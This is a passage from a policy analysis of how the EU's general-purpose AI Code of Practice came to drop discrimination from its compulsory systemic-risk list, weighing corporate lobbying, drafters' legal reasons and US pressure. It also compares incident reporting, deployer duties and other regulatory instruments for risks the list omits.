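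It also helps to look at the requests that drafters refused. If companies got one of the ten changes they asked for, that is much weaker evidence of influence than if they got nine.

### Discrimination in four versions of the EU Code

Thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU Code and published three drafts before the final text. Law firm Akin Gump's summary of the first draft, *EU AI Act in Action*, lists six types of systemic risk. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists five, and its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists four.

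| Version | Main list of systemic risks | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | On the list, as "large-scale illegal discrimination" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN weapons, manipulation, discrimination, loss of human oversight | On the list, as "large-scale, illegal discrimination" |
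| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, loss of control | Optional, as "risk to non-discrimination" |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example to draw on when looking for risks |

The drafters removed only discrimination from the original six. They moved automated AI research, which had its own entry, into the entry on losing control.

The second draft gave two examples of the danger: many people losing out because of automated decisions in important matters, and one biased model passing its bias to many products built on it. Under the third draft, companies had to assess such a risk only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the most advanced capabilities.

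Other omitted risks also became less prominent between those two drafts. The second draft's additional risks, which companies had to consider but not necessarily assess, included surveillance, the dependence of many systems on a few models, and harm to "human agency", which is close to gradual disempowerment. None of these appeared by name in the third draft's optional list. Concentration of power was not in either draft's lists of risks and first appears by name among the examples in the final text.

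### The lobby papers

Two campaign groups that investigate corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, examined the drafting in 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes confidential papers that Google and Microsoft sent to EU member states. Both companies argued, in identical wording, that discrimination should become an optional risk. The third draft then made it optional.

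This meets the first two parts of the test. The identical wording also makes it very unlikely that the companies reached their position separately. They may have worked on the text together or copied it from a trade association.

The argument is weak where it links the papers to the draft. The papers went to national governments, which didn't write the Code. The request could easily have reached the drafters anyway, because government representatives met them and companies could comment on each draft directly. But the investigators don't show who passed it on or how the drafters responded. The drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft, and we don't know how many others made the same request.

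In the third draft's summaries of changes, the drafters credited "stakeholder feedback" for their decisions to require risk tiers only for the listed risks and to change the name "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control". But they gave legal reasons for shortening the list, and didn't mention feedback there.

### Who could speak to the drafters

Companies that develop general-purpose models had their own workshops with the drafting chairs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, fifteen US companies were on the reported list of invitees, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources said they never received the minutes.

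In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions through a website and voted on them, and officials normally took the ten most popular. Sources said officials sometimes avoided controversial ones. Campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejected this account. Its spokesperson, quoted in Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which offered model developers dedicated workshops. According to the announcement, the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society and for companies that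 build on the models.

Meeting developers separately was reasonable because they know which tests are practical and would have to run them. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers, which was true of the process as a whole. But a company with a seat in a small workshop may have more influence than a campaigner who is one of hundreds voting on questions.

The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the Commission manage the process. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman. One of the firms, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. The consultants organised meetings and, according to sources, reviewed or summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not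 automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. Nobody has shown that the consultants changed the list of risks.

Developers had another source of influence, because signing the Code is voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. A code that the largest developers refused to sign would have achieved little, so the drafters had a reason to make concessions even if the developers' arguments didn't persuade them. Google eventually signed, but Meta did not.

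### Protests against the third draft

On March 25, 2025, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen. They came from four political groups in the European Parliament and included the former Spanish minister who had represented the member states. Meyer (2025) reports in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that they called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow the agreed law through a code of practice.

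Like CDT, they objected to the capability test. In their view, a model's capabilities help determine whether the rules cover it, but the developer of a covered model must assess any systemic risk to fundamental rights or democracy.

This is strong evidence of what the negotiators meant, but courts interpret the words that legislators adopted. The capability test comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk, and the negotiators had agreed to that wording.

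Campaigners and academics sent their own letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), whose signatories included the children's rights group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19. They complained that the third draft had also made it optional to assess risks from child sexual abuse material and from intimate images that people hadn't consented to share. They feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code" so that more companies would sign. CDT, whose European office also signed the letter, pointed out in its brief on the third draft that, as a further consequence, outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had identified and wouldn't be required to look for omissions.

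The drafters didn't dismiss these protests. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who chaired one of the drafting groups, told Meyer that the negotiators' letter made strong points about the scope of the law and suggested better wording.

### The drafters' own reasons

The drafters said they had focused the list on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Discrimination never fit that focus well. The second draft traced it to "model propensities", or tendencies such as bias, but tied manipulation directly to capabilities such as persuasion. A lawyer who compared those entries with the Act's definition could reasonably have concluded that discrimination was the weakest item on the list.

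However, the law hadn't changed since December. The second draft already listed "specific to high-impact capabilities" as a consideration in choosing risks, and it still included discrimination. The same thirteen people wrote both drafts, so something must have led them to apply the condition more strictly. Comments from companies could have done so. If so, the legal and lobbying explanations are compatible, because a company can lobby successfully by making a good legal argument.

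The drafters applied their other reason, overlap with other laws, unevenly. Manipulation stayed on the list although the AI Act already prohibits some manipulative techniques, and the third draft's entry on manipulation refers to the Commission's guidelines on that ban. The drafters could answer that the ban applies to finished products and not to the underlying model, but so do most rules on discrimination.

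After the protests, the drafters partly restored the risks. The third draft had described the optional risks as "for potential consideration". The final text, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, requires signatories to start their search from broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, though they can still exclude discrimination under the capability test.

The protesters made a documented request and got part of what they wanted, which by the standard used for Google and Microsoft is evidence that the protesters had influence too. But Google and Microsoft had asked only for discrimination to leave the compulsory list, and it never returned. According to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the process. The change in the protesters'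 favour came after that, so whatever those companies gained from their access, they didn't prevent this restoration.

### Requests that the drafters refused

Industry also opposed risks that stayed on the list. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that others can download, accepted cyber offence as a concrete and measurable risk in *EU AI Act* (2025) but objected to the other three. It cited a study that found no immediate danger from models' help with biological weapons. It also saw no convincing evidence that the best models play a major part in online misinformation, and it described loss of control as closer to science fiction. Hugging Face suggested that the drafters at least move these three risks to the optional list until the next review, but the drafters kept all three on the standard list.

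Google and Microsoft asked for one risk to be removed and it was, while Hugging Face asked for three to be removed and none were. One possible reason is that Google and Microsoft have much more power than Hugging Face. Another is that the Act's definition supported Google and Microsoft's request better, since loss of control and help with weapons plainly depend on what a model can do.

Hugging Face's objections also show that companies want different lists. It argued that large developers have the resources to produce results loosely related to vague risks, while small teams that share their work openly don't. On this view, a list dominated by extreme risks might suit the largest companies by making it harder for small ones to compete. Hugging Face added that the research cited in support of these risks came mainly from companies that benefit when people think their models are powerful. This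 is a reason to check the research independently, but it doesn't show that the risks are imaginary.

On other subjects, industry got a good deal of what it wanted in the third draft, from March 2025, but not everything. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the draft conceded many of the companies' demands on copyright. For example, a duty to check other people's datasets for copyright problems became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about them. The draft also weakened the requirement to publish safety documents. But CDT credited it with strengthening outside assessment before release, which companies had resisted, according to a source who spoke to the investigators.

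### Researchers, security agencies and Washington

Several of the drafters were AI safety researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report. Their priorities may explain why loss of control appeared in every version despite objections from companies such as Hugging Face, but not why discrimination was later dropped, because the same researchers had included it in the first two drafts.

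National security interests fit the timing better. Governments already have agencies that deal with weapons and cyberattacks, and in early 2025 some governments were narrowing their AI work to those threats. In February, a month before the third draft, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The EU's drafters would have known about this. But security agencies have no obvious reason to want discrimination removed from a European code, and no published document shows one asking for it.

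The US government was openly hostile to European technology rules. Vice President JD Vance attacked them at a summit in Paris in February, and Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Meyer that he thought American pressure had played a part. The best-known evidence of that pressure is the letter the US Mission to the EU sent against the Code, but it cannot explain the removal of discrimination from the list, because the Mission sent it in late April, about six weeks after the drafters had made that change. Vance's speech came before the removal, but he complained more generally that Europe was "tightening the screws" on American companies.

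American pressure and corporate lobbying are also hard to separate. If the Commission feared tariffs, Google and Microsoft had more reason to lobby it, and it had more reason to listen. The pressure may therefore have made the lobbying more effective, and it is better understood this way than as an alternative explanation for the change.

### Developers and American state laws

At first sight, developers' positions on American laws suggest that they generally prefer rules on catastrophes to rules on discrimination. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that follow the EU Code, or that have a safety agreement with a federal agency, as complying with the state's rules. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, both companies expressed support while calling for a federal law.

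Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination faced much stronger opposition. Legislators passed it in 2024 to make companies take reasonable care that software used in hiring, lending, housing and similar decisions didn't discriminate. Business and technology groups lobbied against it, and legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump singled the law out in an order against state regulation of AI, claiming it might force models to give false answers. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The following month, before the law took effect, legislators replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027 and relies mainly on notices and explanations for the people affected.

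xAI fits the suspected pattern better than any other developer. Musk had supported SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed, and xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code.

Most other developers don't fit it so well. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although it dealt with weapons and cyberattacks. Its duties were much stricter than those in SB 53. Colorado's original law imposed a general duty of care, and its replacement mainly requires companies to provide information. In both California and Colorado, companies resisted strict duties and the laws that survived were lighter, so the strictness of the duties explains the companies' behaviour at least as well as the subject of the laws does.

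The laws also affect different people. SB 53 applies to a few large developers, while Colorado's law covered employers, banks, landlords and the many small firms that sell them software. Opposition from such a broad group is weak evidence of what frontier developers wanted.

The RAISE Act gives another reason not to infer too much from public endorsements. A political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the bill. A company can endorse a law once it is sure to pass, while people connected to the company work against the politicians who write such laws. Illinois's SB 315 adds little to the comparison, because it adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk after large developers had begun to comply with it.

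### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some critics think companies also shape the list indirectly. If AI executives keep warning about human extinction, the public and legislators may pay less attention to biased hiring software, and the companies then wouldn't need to ask anyone to remove discrimination from the list.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, about 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom read headlines about either AI catastrophes, AI's present harms, or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. All groups worried more about present harms than about catastrophes.

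The experiments are good evidence that the public can worry about more than one kind of risk at a time. They are weaker evidence about the people who draft the list. Reading a few headlines is very different from hearing the same warning for years, and a member of the public can take on another worry without creating work for anyone. A committee that adds a risk creates more work for companies and officials, so it may well have to choose which risks to include.

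The government record is also inconclusive. Britain's institute dropped bias as it concentrated on security, but California's civil rights regulator brought in rules against discriminatory hiring software in October 2025, within days of Newsom signing SB 53. Different officials handled the two sets of rules, which may be the best protection against one subject crowding out the other.

### Influence over one item and over the whole list

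Industry probably contributed to the removal of discrimination from the compulsory list. Two of the largest developers asked for the change in the same words, they had better access to the drafters than their critics did, and the next draft made the change. The drafters also had a respectable legal argument for it and might have done the same without any lobbying. This is less likely because they had twice listed discrimination under the same law, and they kept manipulation on the list even though it also overlaps with other laws.

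The evidence that lobbying shaped the whole list is much weaker. Cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control were in the first draft, and governments had associated similar risks with frontier AI at Bletchley in 2023. Hugging Face tried to get most of the final list removed and failed. No published paper shows a company asking the drafters to leave out concentration of power. The drafters added it as an example at the end of the process, which we would not expect if the largest developers had controlled the text.

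Companies probably had more effect on the whole list through their own safety frameworks. The civil society letter quotes the drafting chairs, who wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting an approach that "many companies are already using". According to the letter, only one of the frameworks the chairs cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. California's legislators also started from what developers were already doing. A risk that companies had left out of their voluntary policies therefore began at a disadvantage, even if nobody lobbied against it. This needn't involve bad faith, because drafters have good reasons to build on methods people have already tried.

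The Commission could settle part of the question by publishing the comments it received on the second draft and the minutes of the workshops for model developers. Those records might show whether the drafters decided to remove discrimination from the list before any company raised it, and which other risks companies asked them to leave out.

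## Choosing how to include a risk

Naming a risk on a list is only one way to regulate it. Drafters can also use a general clause, require reports after harm occurs, or give the duty to someone other than the developer. For example, discrimination was removed from the EU's compulsory list in 2025, but companies that sign the EU Code must still report some discriminatory harms to the AI Office.

### Six instruments compared

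| Instrument | Who carries the duty | What triggers it | How someone could prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named category with acceptance criteria | Developer | A plan to release or use a model | The assessment is missing, or the company went ahead with a model that failed its criteria |
| Catch-all clause | Developer | Someone recognises a severe risk that the list omits | Show that a competent search would have found the risk |
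| Incident reporting | Developer | Learning that its model was involved in a harm | Compare the date the company learned of it with the date it reported |
| Duties on deployers | The hospital, bank or agency that uses the AI | Using AI for a specified task | Inspect records or run a drill |
| Public monitoring of social indicators | A statistics office or regulator | A fixed date each year | Show that the agency didn't publish; no company can be in breach |
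| Law outside AI regulation | Anyone the law binds | The harmful act | Prove the act in court |

A named category creates the clearest duty, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires capability tiers for every specified risk, and these suit some omitted risks badly. If the Commission simply moved concentration of power into Appendix 1.4, companies would have to write tiers for a danger that depends largely on who has access to the model. They might write a tier such as "can draft a plan for governing a country", which could be tested but would be a poor measure of the chance of a coup.

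The Commission could avoid this by creating a second group of risks that every signatory would have to assess. Signatories could choose suitable criteria, such as a limit on how long a few people may have sole use of a new model.

A catch-all clause is most useful for risks that nobody has thought of yet. All five omitted risks already have names, so a drafter worried about one of them has little reason to rely on general wording. A regulator could enforce a catch-all more easily if it could issue a notice naming a newly discovered risk and giving every developer 90 days to assess it. A missing assessment would then prove the breach. Under the EU Code's open-ended search, a warning from the AI Office only obliges companies to consider the risk.

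### Reports within two to fifteen days

Measure 9.3 of the EU Code requires a first report on any serious incident that a company's model led to, directly or indirectly. The deadline depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights

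Infrastructure accidents and violations of fundamental rights have reporting deadlines here, even though neither is a specified risk. A company must report the harm even if it only suspects that its model is reasonably likely to have caused it.

The word "irreversible" narrows the two-day rule considerably. If an AI error cut off a city's electricity for nine hours, the company could argue that the disruption was serious but reversible. If 80 people died in the cold, their deaths would still require the company to report within ten days.

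The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Suppose recruitment software built on a frontier model starts rejecting older applicants in March, and a customer's lawyer tells the developer in November. The fifteen-day period starts in November. If nobody tells the developer, the period may never start. However, the Code does require developers to check sources such as press reports and research papers, and to tell customers about any channels for reporting incidents.

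The first report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. An analysis of the root cause can follow, and the final report is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident. Companies must keep their records for at least five years, so an investigator could compare the date of a customer's email with the date of the report. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to do it.

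Reporting can bring an omitted risk into the full assessment process, because companies must consider serious incidents and near misses when they next search for risks. But this usually happens only after someone has been harmed, which is unacceptable for a risk such as a coup. It may be tolerable for a biased hiring model that a developer can correct.

### Duties on deployers, public monitoring and other law

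CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares frontier AI laws in *Toward a Federal Framework* and points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on developers. Neither law can therefore make a hospital keep enough staff to schedule surgery by hand. A law that put duties on hospitals could require this, and an inspector could check compliance by watching the staff schedule by hand for a day.

Duties on deployers work best for things that deployers control, such as backup records, so drafters would also need to require developers to warn customers about recurring errors.

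Public monitoring suits harms that no single organisation causes, such as a steady fall in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. Its value depends on where the figures come from. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a board of national regulators publishes a yearly overview of the main risks on large online platforms. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first overview for being largely a descriptive compilation and for poorly documenting how it used its sources. A yearly report on gradual disempowerment would have the same weakness if it merely collected AI companies' statements. A finance ministry could avoid this by using its own tax data.

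Other law, such as equality law, applies no matter which model someone uses. But somebody has to discover and prove the breach, usually after the harm has happened, and gaps in other EU laws leave much of the developer's part uncovered.

### Two companies that added categories

Companies can also add risks voluntarily. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve safety frameworks, only Cohere and NVIDIA listed discrimination, and only Cohere listed child sexual exploitation.

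Cohere (2025), which sells AI models to businesses, rates each harm in the setting where its customers would use the model. It rates discriminatory outcomes from software that summarises CVs as high in both likelihood and severity. It rates child sexual exploitation as very high in severity but low in likelihood, because employers usually control what staff do with company software.

Cohere commits to testing its models for both kinds of output in the languages its customers use. It also offers adjustable limits on what a model will produce and revokes access for accounts that abuse its systems. It can monitor for abuse only where it can see how customers use the model. Customers who run the model on their own computers have to do their own monitoring. If one of them uses it to screen job applicants, Cohere may never learn of a biased result.

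*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's framework, lists "at-scale discrimination" alongside cyber offence, CBRN weapons and manipulation. A frontier model would need a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee, though the example given is NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee. NVIDIA doesn't prescribe particular safeguards for discrimination because it considers matching fixed safeguards to risks infeasible across so many models. NVIDIA also said it had no frontier models in development.

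The framework scores each hazard from 1 to 64 with this formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2. A frequent, permanent harm that is as hard as possible to detect and predict scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64 if it happens instantly, but 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 2) = 40 if it builds up gradually. So a company can name an omitted risk and then score it by a method that gives sudden events higher scores. The formula also has no term for the number of people harmed, which is a strange omission when the risk being scored is discrimination "at scale".

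Neither framework has the capability thresholds that METR found in nine of the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Cohere's framework the lowest overall score of the twelve, at 8% against a median of 18%. It also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise worded like that. SB 53 allows fines when a large developer violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains unclear.

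### The costs of a longer list

Each new category needs evaluators who understand it. The EU Code expects evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, shown, for example, by a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. A developer with 24 evaluators can assign six to each risk if it covers four risks, but fewer than three if it covers nine, and a virologist can't simply take over the tests for hiring bias. The Code requires company boards to oversee whether each risk gets appropriate resources, so a developer that adds risks should hire more people, though it may not find them quickly.

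Another danger is that companies fill in more forms without learning more. The DSA provides the best evidence, because it requires very large platforms to assess a broad range of risks every year, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and children. Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first assessments in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* calls these assessments an important step towards transparency but finds they revealed nothing new about the risks or whether safeguards worked.

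Later rounds improved only a little. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) describes a review of reports by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. The reports often exceeded 100 pages, but many statements about risk were vague and claims about safeguards often lacked evidence. Risks to fundamental rights received less attention than other risks. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the European pro-democracy groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress in how the second round dealt with elections.

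These reviews show that reports written under a broad duty can be formulaic, but not that the breadth made them so. The Knight-Georgetown Institute also points to the lack of official guidance on methods and measures, and a short list without such guidance might have led to equally vague reports. The reviewers also wanted the assessments to inform the public, whereas AI companies send most of their evidence to the AI Office.

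The Commission can punish a poor assessment. In May 2026, it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for underestimating the risk of illegal products, as Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*. Mystery shoppers bought products on the site for an independent laboratory to test, and a very high percentage of the phone chargers failed basic safety tests. The Commission also used data from customs and product safety authorities. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the 2024 assessment didn't reflect its current systems.

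Officials could investigate some omitted risks in much the same way. For discrimination, they could run the same kind of hiring audit that researchers use and compare the results with the developer's assessment. No similar test exists for a secret agreement among a company's executives, so a broad duty to assess power concentration would be much harder to enforce without inspectors inside the company.

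Enforcement was also slow. The case opened in October 2024, almost 19 months before the fine (The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys*). The Commission did not accept Temu's plan to fix the problem until October 2026 (Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026)). An AI developer could release several new models in that time.

A longer list can also duplicate other laws. If recruitment software discriminates, the company that sells it and the developer of the underlying model might both have to report the same incident. The EU Code reduces the paperwork slightly by letting developers refer to reports they have already sent to the AI Office, but two authorities could still reach different conclusions about the incident.

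Disputes over scope depend on how a law defines its risks. As *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* explains, the DSA lists four broad categories of systemic risk that platforms must assess, rather than giving a single definition. Temu therefore had little room to argue that unsafe toys fell outside its duty, and the case depended on the quality of its assessment. An AI developer can try to avoid a full assessment by arguing that a risk fails the capability test. Adding a named category for the risk would end that argument, though companies could still dispute the category's limits.

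### The costs of a short list

A risk that is left off the list may end up with no one responsible for it. The EU Code calls for companies to make particular executives responsible for managing systemic risks, and to have a separate executive, who doesn't run research or products, monitor that work. These responsibilities cover the risks a company has identified. If a benefits agency reported thousands of wrongful refusals to a developer that had dismissed this risk, the report might go to customer support, where staff would treat each refusal as an ordinary complaint.

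Omitting a risk can also delay its discovery. Companies monitor a released model mainly for evidence about the risks they have identified, so they may get evidence of an omitted risk only through a scandal or a lawsuit. Legislators may also be slow to respond, since SB 53's yearly review doesn't cover the law's list of harms.

The burdens of a long list are easier to see, because companies and officials bear them immediately and can complain during drafting. The people an omitted risk will harm usually don't know yet that they have a stake in the list. That is a reason to make at least one organisation responsible for each omitted risk, even if it doesn't justify a full assessment before each release.

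### A sample clause for infrastructure accidents

A clause covering accidents might read:

> Before releasing a frontier model, and every six months afterward, a developer must assess the risk that the model's outputs or actions, in any reasonably foreseeable use, will (a) interrupt electricity, water, health care, transport or payments for more than 100,000 people for more than 24 hours, or (b) kill or seriously injure more than 50 people within 12 months through a common cause. This duty applies even if nobody attacks or misuses the model.

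This would cover the hypothetical grid failure that killed 80 people. It would also cover the triage software that caused 400 deaths in a year, because all 400 resulted from the same flaw.

Part (b) could easily be too broad. A model with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to 51 serious injuries a year because some people follow its bad medical advice. If "bad advice" counted as a common cause, the clause would cover almost any popular model. A better version would define a common cause as a specific fault that an engineer could correct, such as a bad update or a tendency to misplace decimal points. It would also count only the deaths and injuries beyond those expected without the model, so that a model that saves more patients than it harms wouldn't qualify.

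Replacing "will" with "could contribute to" would widen the clause much further. An outage might then count because an engineer had asked a chatbot for advice, even if the advice made no difference.

Other small changes would make the clause too narrow. If it used "errors" instead of "outputs or actions", a developer could exclude the scheduling agent that delayed a patient's surgery while working exactly as designed. If it used "permitted use", a developer could ban work on critical infrastructure in its terms of service and then ignore the utilities that were obviously using its model. The clause's thresholds also exclude some serious accidents. Unsafe water in a town of 60,000 people would fall outside part (a) no matter how long it lasted, and would meet part (b) only if more than 50 people died or became seriously ill.

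To prove a breach, officials would first ask for the assessment. If it included a claim that the model handles faulty sensors safely, they could have an independent laboratory test that claim by sending the model false readings from a simulated water plant.

### Matching the omitted risks to the instruments

| Omitted risk | Main instrument | Supporting instrument | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | Named category, with criteria for access and approval instead of capability tiers | Public law requiring government AI to obey courts | The developer holds the access records, and a report after a coup would come too late |
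| Gradual disempowerment | Public monitoring of social indicators | Duties on public agencies to keep trained staff and human review | No single developer causes or can measure the whole harm, but each agency controls how far it depends on AI |
| Mass surveillance | Law outside AI regulation, such as a warrant requirement | A duty on developers to tell a legislative committee about models they adapt for security agencies | The law binds the agency whichever model it uses, while developers hold evidence that the agency may keep secret |
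| Infrastructure accidents | Duties on deployers to keep and practise backup systems | Incident reporting, and a narrow named category like the sample clause | Operators can limit the damage from any failure, but only the developer can correct a fault that many sectors share |
| Large-scale discrimination | Equality law | A duty on developers to test for common biases and share the results, plus incident reporting | Courts can already judge the employer's decision, but employers can't find or correct a model's bias without the developer's help |
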